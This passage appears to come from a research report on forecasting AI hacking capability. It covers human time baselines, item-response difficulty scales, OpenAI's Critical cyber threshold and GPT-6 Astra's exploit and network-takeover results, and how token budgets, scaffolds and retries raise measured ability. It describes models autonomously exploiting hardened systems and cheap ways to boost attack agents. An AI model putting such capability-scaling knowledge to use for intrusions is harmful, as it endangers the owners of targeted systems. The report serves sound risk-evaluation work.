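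METR's times have a different bias. Its contractors have little background on each task, so METR thinks its figures probably overestimate how long a professional would need for equivalent work in a familiar job. A task that METR lists at two hours is therefore closer to two hours' work for a new hire than for an experienced employee.

These errors matter less for the trend if they change all task times by the same factor. If every recorded time were a third of the true one, every horizon would also be a third of its true length, but the doubling time would still be right.

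The trend does change if the error grows with task length. METR averages only successful attempts, so someone who gives up after ten hours does not add to the average. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* gives the example of one task that takes people between 1 and 10 hours and another that takes between 1 and 100. If both have recorded times at all, those times will be about the same, presumably because only the quick attempts at the second task finish. Long tasks would then look shorter than they are. If each doubling of recorded time represented 1.2 doublings of true time, a measured doubling time of five months would really be 4.2 months.

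Estimated times can be even worse. The same contributor distrusts METR's figures for one task because the dataset lists the easy version at 18 hours and the hard version at 10. Using AI to make the estimates does not necessarily solve the problem. When Liu and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 to estimate times for Cybench tasks, both models ranked the tasks in roughly the right order but consistently overestimated the times.

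AISI accepts that human baselines are imperfect, and it has only a few for its six longest tasks, but it argues that they are more objective than the alternatives. This is a good argument for timing people, but not for estimating how long they would take. A forecaster would gain more from timing several experts on each of the longest tasks, and recording how long the unsuccessful ones tried, than from adding more short tasks.

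### Tasks that are hard for people but easy for AI

Even a perfectly measured human time may not reflect how hard a task is for an AI model. AISI notes that models struggle with some tasks that people finish quickly, but easily complete others that people find hard. METR expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across different kinds of economically valuable work.

The effect is visible even within METR's suite. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If its chance of success had been 50% on each task, six attempts would have produced all passes or all failures on only about 3% of them. Human times in this range did not distinguish the tasks GPT-5 could do from those it could not.

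This scatter makes the fitted curve flatter. If a model's chance of success on any given task falls by 1.2 logits when the human time doubles, but tasks of equal human time vary in difficulty with a standard deviation of 2 logits, the fitted slope would be about 0.78 logits per doubling. For a model with a 50% horizon of one hour, the 80% horizon would fall from 27 minutes to 17. A low 80% horizon may therefore mean that human time is a poor guide to difficulty, not that the model is inconsistent.

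The scatter matters more for predicting when AI will succeed at a particular task than for measuring the overall trend, where differences between tasks partly average out. In the same example, 2 logits correspond to 1.67 doublings of human time. If horizons double every five months, AI would reach a 50% success rate on a task one standard deviation harder than its human time suggests about eight months after the horizon reached that time, and on a task one standard deviation easier about eight months before.

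Some of these mismatches are predictable. A search through a large body of text may take a person weeks, but many copies of a model can divide it up and finish quickly. METR therefore doesn't count work as one long task if people could easily split it into independent pieces. Under that rule, checking a thousand files separately for the same kind of flaw is a short task repeated a thousand times. Building a working exploit is closer to METR's idea of a long task, because each attempt reveals problems that affect the next. Cyber evaluators who use human times should apply the same rule, or a model's horizon could jump just because the suite contains many such searches.

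## Placing threshold-level tasks on the scale before models solve them

Forecasters most need to know how difficult a threshold-level task is while every model still fails it, which is when test results provide the least information about its difficulty. Evaluators can use substitutes for a fitted difficulty, such as human working time, but only after they have decided exactly what the task is.

### From a written threshold to a set of tasks

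OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two cyber thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI may not deploy a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm, and a Critical model needs safeguards even during development. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*, High covers models that could help with tasks ranging from complex intrusions to zero-day exploits, which use flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about.

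OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives two conditions for Critical, either of which is enough:

- With no human involved, the model can find unknown flaws and build working exploits for them, at every level of severity, in "many hardened real-world critical systems".
- The model can devise and carry out new strategies for entire attacks on hardened targets, given only a high-level goal.

OpenAI released its first High model in February 2026. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out a Critical rating for GPT-6 Astra, which was still in development. The evidence came mainly from tests run over the previous few days. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra had crossed the Critical threshold. A good forecast would have given OpenAI longer to prepare.

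The Frontier Model Forum found that other developers' thresholds mostly concern autonomous attacks and help for unskilled attackers. However a threshold is worded, an evaluator has to decide which targets count, how much help the model may have and how often it must succeed.

Whether a model appears to cross a threshold can depend on which targets it is tested against. OpenAI's experts set Astra to work on a browser and an operating-system kernel, and it broke into both. Irregular tested Astra on 226 challenges against real systems, and *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports no successful attack on a "fully hardened" target. Small differences in a target's configuration also matter. According to OpenAI, Astra's first working browser attack took 29 hours, but the experts then found that the test build lacked some of the protections in the commercial release. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt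 the attack to that release. In one of Irregular's browser challenges, the sandbox that separates web content from the rest of the computer was off, so a success there was not a full compromise.

Evaluators also need a written rule for what help a model can get. OpenAI's experts supervised Astra for safety and checked its results, but they could not share their knowledge or steer the research. Astra had the source code, standard research tools, web access and up to 64 sub-agents. An expert who pointed it towards a promising part of the program would have made the task easier, perhaps by a lot. A task therefore has no single difficulty until the evaluator fixes the conditions.

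OpenAI's wording sets no success rate. Irregular's *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results* proposes that the evaluator pick a rate in advance, such as 10%, plot the model's success rate at each level of difficulty, and find the difficulty at which the curve falls to the chosen rate.

In the one-parameter model, a model has a 10% chance of solving a task 2.20 logits (382 points) above its ability and an 80% chance of solving one 1.39 logits (241 points) below it. If the best models gain 300 points a year, they will reach a 10% success rate on a given task about two years before they reach 80%. The threat that the policy describes should determine which rate to use. A low rate makes sense if the attacker can retry without being noticed, and a high rate makes sense if a single failure would expose the attack.

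Irregular's results for two OpenAI models show how much depends on this choice.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Both models' curves cross the 10% rate between Hard and Elite, although Astra solved 86 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol only 34. Astra's curve crosses 50% between Easy and Medium, while GPT-5.6 Sol's is below 50% even on Easy. A single crossing point can hide most of the difference between two models, so evaluators should publish the whole curve with it.

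The Elite band has only seven challenges. If a model had a 35% chance of solving each one, it would still fail all seven about 5% of the time. It would take 29 straight failures to show, with 95% confidence, that the success rate is below 10%.

Thresholds also change. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announces a revision of the framework. Evaluators who have recorded each task's difficulty can choose different tasks to match a threshold's new wording without refitting the scale.

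### What ten failures reveal

Suppose a model attempts a task ten times and fails every time. If each attempt is independent and has a chance p of success, the chance of ten failures is (1 − p)¹⁰. The largest p that is still plausible at the 95% level is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.259

The log-odds for that p are ln(0.259/0.741), or −1.05. In the one-parameter model the log-odds equal θ − δ, so the task's difficulty is at least 1.05 logits (183 points) above the model's ability, with 95% confidence.

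The same ten failures set no upper limit, because they only become more likely as the task gets harder.

| Difficulty above the model's ability | Chance of success per attempt | Chance of ten failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 logits (183 points) | 26% | 5% |
| 2 logits (347 points) | 12% | 28% |
| 4 logits (695 points) | 1.8% | 83% |
| 8 logits (1,390 points) | 0.03% | 99.7% |

The last two rows fit the evidence almost equally well, but at 300 points a year they are more than two years apart.

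An OpenAI test called Sandbox Bench has the same problem on a larger scale. Models must find and exploit flaws in 22 pieces of software. GPT-5.6 Sol failed 21 of the tasks, and Astra then solved at least nine of those 21. No one could have told from GPT-5.6 Sol's failures alone which tasks Astra would solve.

More failed attempts raise the lower bound slowly. A hundred failures put the task at least 607 points above the model, and a thousand put it at least 1,009 points above. Each tenfold increase in attempts adds about 400 points, which corresponds to a factor of ten in the odds. A single failure shows very little because it is consistent with a task 511 points below the model's ability.

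Failures by weaker models raise the lower bound on a task's difficulty less than failures by stronger ones. If a model two logits weaker also fails ten times, the bound rises only from 1.05 to 1.21 logits, whereas ten more failures by the stronger model would raise it to 1.82. Evaluators therefore get a tighter bound by spending their budget on the strongest model they have.

These figures assume the task has a discrimination of 1 and the evaluator knows the model's ability exactly. With a discrimination of 0.5, the bound from ten failures doubles to 2.10 logits, and with a discrimination of 2 it halves. Nobody can estimate the discrimination of a task that has no successes. The task may also be impossible, in which case any finite difficulty is wrong.

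One success is enough to put an upper bound on a task's difficulty. If the model succeeds once in ten attempts, the best estimate of the difficulty is 2.20 logits above the model's ability, and the upper bound is 5.27 logits above it, with 95% confidence.

Before that first success, an upper limit has to come from a prediction of the task's difficulty that doesn't rely on passes and failures. Suppose a prediction method's past errors have followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 250 points. The method places a new task 200 points above the best model, and the model then fails it ten times. Combining the prediction with the failures by Bayes' rule gives a median of about 470 points above the model, with a 95% interval from roughly 190 to 840. If the standard deviation were 500 points, the interval would run from about 260 to 1,420. The upper end changes much more because it depends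 on how accurate the prediction is, while the failures mostly determine the lower end.

### Expert scoring

The most direct way to predict difficulty is to ask security experts. Irregular has turned their judgments into a scoring system, SOLVE, for tasks that involve finding flaws and building exploits. *Introducing SOLVE* describes a score meant to depend only on the challenge, whether the solver is a person or an AI model. According to Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+*, leading AI developers have used SOLVE for 18 months, and SOLVE+ extends it to whole attacks.

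SOLVE+ covers six capabilities, including exploit development, avoiding detection and planning. These are divided into 21 sub-capabilities, most of which are scored separately for each step of an attack. Each sub-capability has a reference table that explains what the scores mean. For example, the score for the size of an information search is 0 if the task supplies the information and 10 if the target is actively hiding it. A fixed weighted average then combines the sub-capability scores into one score per capability.

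Scores above 4 indicate work for an experienced researcher, scores above 7 work for an expert, and scores above 9 work for the best in the field. To combine the capability scores c₁ to cₙ within a step, Irregular uses the formula

step score = ln(e^c₁ + … + e^cₙ − (n − 1))

The hardest capability mostly determines a step's score, so a step that scores 3.0 on exploit development and 1.9 on avoiding detection comes out at 3.2. The same formula combines the step scores into a score for the whole attack, and adding a fifth of the planning score gives the total. Ten steps of 3.0 each, all within a newcomer's reach, combine to 5.3. A planning score of 5 raises the total to 6.3, near the top of the range for an experienced researcher.

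The arithmetic resembles that of the logit scale, but one SOLVE+ point does not necessarily equal one logit. A forecaster would have to fit a line relating the scores of solved tasks to their fitted difficulties, then extend it to the unsolved tasks. That extension is risky if difficulty rises faster at the top of the scale. Irregular also calls the scale subjective, and its scores reflect difficulty for people, which can differ from difficulty for models.

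Results on Irregular's older task suite give expert scoring some support. Until mid-2025, leading models scored near zero on tasks that SOLVE rated hard, while their results on easy and medium tasks were already improving steadily (Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*). The experts had therefore ranked the hard tier correctly relative to the others. By late autumn, the models were succeeding on about 60% of hard tasks. If "near zero" means 2%, that is a rise of about 750 points in roughly half a year. Changes in scaffolds between the tests may account for part of the rise, but an evaluator who expected models to need years to solve hard tasks would have been badly wrong.

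The FrontierCyber results in the table above are less encouraging, because only the Elite band clearly differs in difficulty from the others. Converted to logits, GPT-5.6 Sol's scores put the Easy, Medium and Hard bands within 40 points of one another, with Easy as the hardest. Astra's scores put Easy 240 points below Medium, but they also put Hard about 70 points below Medium. These three bands share only 219 challenges, so chance could explain that reversal, but it is unlikely to have hidden a large gap in the expected direction for both models.

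Depending on the FrontierCyber challenge, the model may need to discover a new flaw or use a known one. None of the flaws are planted, so the difficulty is harder to judge. But threshold-level tasks are increasingly like this, so FrontierCyber is the more relevant test of expert judgement.

Experts also seem to disagree more about harder tasks. When Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, asked nine cybersecurity experts how much an AI model would help attackers if it could solve particular benchmark tasks, the estimates varied more as the tasks became harder. The experts were judging the effect on attacks rather than difficulty, but both require them to reason about capabilities beyond their experience. Language models acting as experts gave narrower ranges, and their estimates of total risk fell further below the human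 ones as the tasks became harder. Replacing people with models would therefore make the predictions look more certain without making them more accurate.

Irregular requires peer review of the scores before it uses a new scenario. Having several experts score each task independently and publishing all their scores would help forecasting more, because the spread of scores gives a first estimate of the prediction error.

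### Demand rubrics

A demand rubric describes how much of one kind of ability a task requires. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) introduces 18 rubrics. Eleven cover mental abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover broad fields of knowledge, and two cover features that make any task harder, namely how unusual it is and how much work it involves. Each rubric runs from level 0 to "5+" and includes example questions for every level.

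A language model used the rubrics to rate 16,108 questions from existing benchmarks, and these questions became a test set called ADeLe. Zhou and colleagues then ran 15 language models on it and found the level each could handle on every scale. If a model's levels on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a new task demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, the model will probably fail because it falls short on the second scale.

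This approach suits unsolved tasks because a task's demand levels don't depend on which models have attempted it. Zhou and colleagues report that predictors using these levels outperformed those using the question text directly. The advantage was greatest on new tasks and new benchmarks, which are what a forecaster has to deal with.

Applying ADeLe to hacking would take more work. The rubrics have no scale for security skills, and Zhou and colleagues tested language models on benchmark questions, whereas hacking agents use tools for hours. Many demanding tasks may also fall in the "5+" level, so a task just out of reach would get the same label as one that is years from being solved. A forecaster would need to divide that level further, with examples, before using ADeLe near a threshold.

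The scale for the amount of work would be especially useful for cyber ranges. An attack with 32 steps is hard even if every step is easy, because a model that succeeds at each step 95% of the time completes all 32 only 19% of the time. A model may overcome this difficulty by making fewer careless errors, without learning any new hacking skill. A forecaster who knows which kind of difficulty a task has can judge which improvements would let a model complete it.

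### Prediction from task features

A cheaper method is to train a statistical model to predict difficulty from a task's description. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* tried this on 5,230 agent tasks from 17 benchmarks, including cybersecurity ones. The procedure has three steps:

1. Fit the one-parameter model to results from 497 agents, which gives each task a difficulty.
2. Have a language model reason about each task in writing, without attempting it, and measure features of the text. One feature is how uncertain other language models are about each next word.
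3. Fit a regression that predicts a task's difficulty from these features, and test it on tasks left out of the fit.

The rank correlation between predicted and fitted difficulty was 0.399 when the regression was trained on other tasks from the same benchmark. For a benchmark left out of training, the correlation was 0.225, compared with 0.101 for a prediction based only on the length of the description.

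These correlations are too weak to place a single task on the scale. If difficulties roughly follow a bell curve, a rank correlation of 0.225 means that the method picks the harder of two tasks about 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It would reduce the typical error in estimated difficulty by only about 3% compared with assuming that every task is average. With a correlation of 0.399, these figures rise to about 64% and 9%.

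The regression also predicts only how hard a task is relative to others in the same benchmark. Even perfect predictions of this kind would not show how hard a new suite of threshold-level tasks is relative to an old suite, which the forecaster needs to know.

The weakness would not have shown up in a more common accuracy measure, which is how often a successful attempt gets a higher predicted chance of success than a failed one. The fitted difficulties score 0.937 on this measure, but assigning every task the same difficulty still scores 0.715, because strong agents succeed more often whatever the task. Anyone assessing a difficulty predictor should check whether it ranks the tasks correctly.

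Text-based prediction is better suited to finding faulty tasks. A task that proves much harder than its description suggests may have a broken grader or an impossible goal, and one that proves much easier may have a solution that appeared in the models' training data. An evaluator with fifty unsolved tasks could use these mismatches to decide which to inspect first. Predicting difficulty from text used about a twenty-fifth as many tokens as running ten attempts per task.

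### Credit for partial progress

Evaluators can also look at how far models get before they fail. This is probably the best guide when a task has clear stages because, unlike the other three methods, it uses the models' own performance on the task.

ExploitBench has such stages. For each of its 41 tasks, CAISI gives the model a vulnerable version of Chrome's JavaScript engine and the patch that fixes it. The lowest of the sixteen results require the model to reach the flawed code and cause a crash. Higher ones require it to control the program's memory and then what the program does next, and the top one requires it to run code of its choosing.

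Kimi K3 scored 32% in July 2026, or about five of the sixteen results per task. NIST reports that it reached the top result on none of the 41 tasks, while the most cyber-capable models reached it on an average of 20. If the tasks are equally hard, Kimi K3's 41 failures put the top result at least 2.58 logits (448 points) above its ability. A pass/fail score would not have shown that Kimi K3 got well past the start, as its partial credit does.

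Results on lower stages can help to place the top one. In an invented example, a model attempts 41 tasks. It causes a crash on 80% of them, controls the program's memory on 50% and redirects the program on 20%, but never runs its own code. The first three stages are at −1.39, 0 and 1.39 logits relative to the model's ability. If the stages are evenly spaced, the top one is at 2.77 logits, where the model has a 6% chance of success. It would then fail all 41 tasks only about 8% of the time, so failing them all is weak evidence that the last step is larger than the others. Statistical models for ordered stages can estimate the spacing properly, but they still need an assumption about a stage that nobody has reached.

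Progress through a cyber range shows why it is risky to assume even spacing. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average but completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. A forecaster who saw only the average might have thought the model was far from completing the attack.

Partial credit also can't predict a sudden jump in ability. According to OpenAI, Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench by 1 September. The strongest models in the July assessment reached the top result on about half the tasks, so their ability was roughly level with its difficulty. A model that reaches it on all 41 tasks is at least 2.58 logits above that level. Taken at face value, that is a gain of more than 450 points within about two months, or about 18 months of progress at 300 points a year.

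Part of that gain may not reflect greater ability. OpenAI suspected that Astra's training data included material about the benchmark's flaws, so it built a new version from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. On that version, Astra still ran its own code far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, and with fewer tokens, so leaked solutions cannot explain the whole improvement. Differences between OpenAI's test conditions and those in the July assessment may also have contributed to the gain.

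### Known flaws, new flaws and the tasks already solved

ExploitBench covers only half of OpenAI's first condition for Critical, because it tells the model where the flaw is, and the policy requires the model to find the flaw as well. Suppose a model can exploit half the flaws it knows about but finds a usable one in only 30% of its attempts. It would succeed at the whole task 15% of the time, which puts it 1.73 logits (301 points) above exploitation alone in difficulty. If models improve by 300 points a year, a forecast based only on exploiting known flaws would be about a year too early.

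The gap can be smaller, because a model that searches for itself can choose the flaw that is easiest to exploit. A strong model's score on a test of known flaws may also partly reflect its ability to find new ones. While working on OpenAI's 20 newer flaws, Astra discovered two previously unknown flaws and used them in an exploit.

By December 2026, models had solved many tasks that require them to find their own way in.

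| Test | What the model must do | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox Bench | Find and exploit flaws in software, given its source code | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| FrontierCyber | Achieve a set outcome on real systems, through new or known flaws | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| FrontierCyber, Elite band only | The same, on the targets Irregular predicted to be hardest | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
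| Zero Energy | Take over a well-secured network with no planted route | Failed every attempt | Succeeded in every completed run |

OpenAI's expert-led tests add the browser and the operating-system kernel, where Astra had a working attack within 12 hours. These are the closest matches to the first condition for Critical, while AISI's Zero Energy range is closer to the second. The first condition requires success against "many" hardened systems, and OpenAI has described successes against two. Treating the threshold as crossed was still prudent, because waiting for many successes would have meant developing a dangerous model without the required safeguards. The evidence is weaker for measuring difficulty, since one success in one attempt shows only that the task is no more than 2.94 logits (511 points) above the model's ability.

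The seven Elite challenges are the clearest examples of unsolved tasks in this group. Evaluators can't yet tell whether these challenges are slightly or far too hard for Astra, and some may have no solution that anyone could find. When a task uses a known flaw, the patch at least proves that the flaw exists.

Tasks that require finding new flaws also make poor anchors. When a model finds a flaw, the evaluators report it and the developer fixes it, so the next model is tested on a different target. Evaluators can keep a copy of the old version, but once the flaw is public, later models may have been trained on descriptions of it. To link one year's tests to the next, evaluators need a private, frozen set of unsolved targets, with several attempts by today's best models already recorded.

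## How token budgets, scaffolds and repeated attempts change measured ability

Evaluators can compare today's recorded attempts with next year's only if they know how the models were run. Item response theory assumes that each test-taker has one fixed ability, which is reasonable for a pupil sitting a timed exam. But an AI agent's chance of success changes with its scaffold, token budget and number of tries, so the fitted ability describes the model together with these settings. If evaluators double the token budget between two tests, the same model will usually appear more able on the second.

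### Larger token budgets

Until late 2025, evaluators generally assumed extra tokens made little difference, because agents lost track of their work or got stuck long before the budget ran out. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a study with Irregular, tested that assumption on private hacking tasks. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed up to 1,000 turns (agent steps). Both also compressed the agent's earlier history so it could keep working once that history exceeded what the model can read at once.

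Success rates kept rising at token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual, especially for models released in November 2025. In AISI's results, each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The study had too few attempts to measure success rates precisely, and it could not fully separate the model's contribution from the scaffold's.

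AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with a budget of two million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. In the one-parameter model, that is a rise of 2.10 logits, or 364 points. If the best models gain 300 points a year, the larger budget raises measured ability as much as about 15 months of progress would.

Larger token budgets also help models get further in long attacks. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models on two cyber ranges at several budgets. Progress rose with the logarithm of the tokens used and showed no plateau. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens increased progress by up to 59%. Differences between models were larger. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o (August 2024) completed an average of 1.7 steps of The Last Ones, one of the two ranges, while Opus 4.6 (February 2026)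 completed 9.8.

Agents can't complete some tasks below a certain token budget. AISI reports that no model finished The Last Ones with a budget under 30 million tokens. Longer tasks need more tokens, so agents are more likely to hit a fixed cap on them. A cap therefore changes the relative difficulty of tasks as well as the measured ability of agents. With a cap of 10 million tokens, The Last Ones looks impossible, while a short CTF task is about as hard as with a larger budget.

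### Why newer models gain more

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* compares ten models released between April 2025 and April 2026 on 71 of AISI's CTF tasks. All ten were still improving at 50 million tokens, by a lenient test that required a gain of only one percentage point per tenfold increase in budget. Newer models tended to gain more from extra tokens, with a rank correlation of 0.944 between release date and gain, where 1 would mean that every newer model gained more than every older one.

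The same study breaks the progress between generations into three parts. On tasks of average difficulty, its fitted trends imply the following changes from the oldest model to the newest:

- The chance that a model could solve a given task in at least two of five attempts rose by about 49 percentage points.
- On the tasks it could solve, its success rate rose by about 22 points.
- On those tasks, it wrote about a quarter as many tokens before succeeding.

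The last change matters when the cap is tight, because a model can then score higher simply by wasting fewer tokens.

Evaluators can't use software tests to work out how to correct cyber scores for token budget. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming tasks, nearly doubling the budget to 30 million tokens raised scores by only 0.3 percentage points on average. A general capability scale built from tests with fixed token budgets could therefore be about right for programming but understate hacking ability.

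### Lyptus's rerun

The Decoder reported that GPT-5.3-Codex's 50% horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when Lyptus raised the budget from two million tokens to ten million. That increase is 1.76 doublings, equivalent to ten months of progress at the recent pace in Lyptus's study.

Lyptus reran only the tasks the model had failed, so the reported gain reflects both a larger token budget and a second try. Even at the same budget, a second try at each failure would raise a 50% success rate to 75% if the tries were independent. How far that would move the horizon depends on how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If the log-odds of success fall by 1.2 with each doubling of the time humans need, the second try alone would raise the horizon from 3.1 to 5.2 hours. If they fall by 0.6, it would raise the horizon to 8.6 hours, accounting for most of the reported gain.

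These figures are probably too high, because attempts at the same task are rarely independent. But they show that 10.5 hours does not cleanly measure what a model can do with ten million tokens. Lyptus could separate the effect of the larger budget from that of the extra attempt by also rerunning the failures at two million tokens.

### Repeated attempts

A model with a 10% chance of success on each independent try has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Under OpenAI's rule of sixteen tries per range, this chance would be 81%.

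If an evaluator scores the best of ten attempts but treats the score as if it came from one, the model looks more able than it is. The size of the error depends on how hard the task is.

| Chance of success per try | Chance of at least one success in ten | Apparent gain in ability |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 408 points |
| 10% | 65% | 490 points |
| 50% | 99.9% | 1,204 points |

No fixed correction converts best-of-ten scores into single-try scores, so evaluators should publish the result of every try.

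The calculation also assumes that the model's chance of success on each task is known, but evaluators often know only the average across a suite. Suppose a model succeeds in 10% of its attempts across 100 tasks that look equally hard. That average could come from very different sets of success rates on the individual tasks. Each new run also starts with the same knowledge and blind spots.

| Pattern behind the 10% average | Tasks solved at least once in ten tries |
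|---|---|
| A 10% chance on every task | 65 |
| A 20% chance on half the tasks, none on the rest | 45 |
| Certain success on ten tasks, none on the rest | 10 |

On CWE-bench, GPT-6 Astra tended to solve a task on every attempt or on none, which differs from the pattern the one-parameter model predicts.

This dependence also makes ability estimates look too precise. If results on the same task have a correlation of 0.5, ten tries give only as much information as 1.8 independent ones. Analysts can allow for this by adding a term for each pairing of model and task, which they can estimate from repeated tries.

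Splitting a token budget across several attempts can produce a different score from spending it all on one. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* compares the two approaches on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity. On TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, six models solved an average of 72.0% of tasks at least once in ten runs of one million tokens each, compared with 65.7% in a single run of ten million. But newer models gained less from splitting the budget, and Opus 4.6 did better with one long run. On The Last Ones, splitting 100 million tokens into ten attempts would leave 10 million for each, while a full attack has needed 30 million.

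### How cheaply an attacker can improve an agent

Attackers choose their own budgets and scaffolds, and they can often try again. AISI's range study found that using ten times as many tokens takes no particular technical skill. The study of ten models used only larger budgets, automatic summaries of earlier work and repeated submissions. These methods are simple and general, so the results are a lower limit on what more elaborate methods could achieve.

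These methods are also inexpensive. At AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, an attempt cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Irregular's attempts ranged from under $1 on easier challenges to nearly $100 on a few hard ones.

A task can be affordable to solve even when a model rarely succeeds at it. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* proposes reporting the expected cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. On one cryptography challenge, a leading model succeeded in 1.7% of its attempts, which puts the challenge about 700 points above the model's ability. At $3.81 per attempt, the expected cost of a success was $224.

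On a longer challenge, the model succeeded 4.16% of the time at $40.18 per attempt, or $965 per success. The successful run cost $7.15, so abandoning unpromising runs early might make each success much cheaper. These estimates are rough. If the 4.16% rate reflects one success in 24 attempts, the 95% interval for the cost per success runs from about $190 to $38,000.

Cost per success also leaves out the risk that a failed attempt alerts the defenders.

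### Fixing the budget

Evaluators can deal with these effects in three ways. The simplest is to give every model the same budget and scaffold, as AISI does with its cap of 2.5 million tokens and CAISI does with its weighted-token limit. These tests are cheap to run, and no model can score higher because it had a larger budget.

The drawback of a low token cap is that the score understates what a model can do. The cap can also make progress look too slow, because newer models gain more from extra tokens and so their scores are lowered by more. In this invented example, the older model gains 100 points from each tenfold increase in budget, and the newer one gains 260.

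| Token budget | Older model | Newer model, one year later | Progress in the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million | 1,000 | 1,300 | 300 points |
| 50 million | 1,130 | 1,638 | 508 points |

Suppose a threshold-level task has a difficulty of 1,900 points. The best model would reach that level two years after the newer model's release if the lower-budget trend continues, and after about six months if the higher-budget trend does. AISI similarly concludes from its own data that larger budgets reveal "faster frontier progress".

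Evaluators also change their token budgets over time. AISI's 50-million-token results on practitioner and expert tasks cover only models released since August 2025, while its 2.5-million-token results go back to GPT-3.5 Turbo. Joining the two series would mistake the effect of the larger budget for progress in the models. The same error can distort the link between two task suites. If the models run on both suites had ten times as many tokens on the newer one, its tasks would look easier than they are.

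### Reporting a curve

Evaluators can run each model with a large token budget and plot its success rate against the tokens used. If they record how many tokens the model had used when it succeeded, one attempt capped at 50 million tokens also gives the results for lower caps. For example, an attempt that succeeds after 12 million tokens counts as a failure at a cap of 10 million and a success at a cap of 20 million. This works as long as the model doesn't pace itself according to the budget it expects.

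A curve across token budgets therefore costs no more than a single score at the largest budget. At AISI's average of $10 per attempt, five attempts at each of 71 tasks cost about $3,550 per model. The same tests would cost far less at 2.5 million tokens. Long runs also need test environments that stay stable for hours.

If success is still rising at the largest token budget tested, the final score is only a lower limit on what the model can do. A plateau is harder to interpret, since the model may have reached its limit or the scaffold may be holding it back. Two of the five models in the June 2026 study levelled off on The Last Ones. Sonnet 4.5 seems to have reached the limit of its ability, while Mythos Preview was already completing most of the steps.

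AISI and Irregular suggest choosing a token budget by plotting the cost per success against the budget. The cost is high at very small budgets because almost no attempts succeed. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again when extra tokens mostly prolong attempts that have already gone wrong. The lowest point is the best guide to what an attacker with limited money would do. It is less useful for estimating what a well-funded group could achieve, since that group may accept a high cost per success.

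### Adding terms for scaffold and budget

Analysts can also keep results from different setups and account for the differences statistically. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, did this for scaffolds by splitting an agent's ability into a part for the language model, θₘ, and a part for the scaffold, θₛ:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θₘ + θₛ − δ)))

The formula predicts how well a language model and a scaffold will do together if both appear in the data, even if never in combination. It also helps link benchmarks, because two leaderboards with few agents in common may still share many language models and scaffolds.

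Ge and colleagues tested the method on four coding benchmarks, two of which were varied enough to test it on new combinations. They measured how often the method gave a successful attempt a higher predicted chance of success than a failed one.

| Prediction for unseen combinations | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Each task's average success rate | 0.852 | 0.839 |
| Model part plus scaffold part | 0.930 | 0.923 |
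| Ordinary fit that has seen all the results | 0.949 | 0.935 |

The split recovers at least 80% of the possible improvement over the average. In another check on Terminal-Bench, the model parts correlated at 0.974 with abilities estimated from a single common scaffold.

This accuracy is weaker evidence that ability is the sum of the two parts, because when Ge and colleagues replaced the sum with the larger part, accuracy on held-out results fell only from 0.939 to 0.937. A forecaster also needs to estimate the ability itself, where the error is larger. For 30 unseen combinations on SWE-bench Verified, the predicted ability was off by an average of 0.79 logits, or 137 points. Running the new agent on about ten randomly chosen tasks gave an equally good estimate.

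The estimated effects of scaffolds are also uncertain. Of the 72 scaffolds in the combined analysis, 46 appeared only once, so the fit can't separate the quality of those scaffolds from a lucky pairing with a model. The middle 42 scaffolds lie within about 170 points of one another, while the language models span about 1,500. Scaffolds therefore matter much less than models over the whole record, but 170 points is more than enough to reverse the order of two leading models. Ge and colleagues warn that separating scaffold effects from model effects may fail as developers train models for particular scaffolds.

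Nobody seems to have published a cyber scale with a budget term. The obvious version would add a multiple of the logarithm of the budget to each agent's ability:

ability = θₘ + θₛ + γₘ × log₁₀(budget / 2.5 million)

Here γₘ is the number of logits that a language model gains from a tenfold increase in budget. It has to differ between models because newer ones gain more. The formula would also need a term for task length, since a cap affects long tasks most. All of this would be hard to estimate from a few dozen models.

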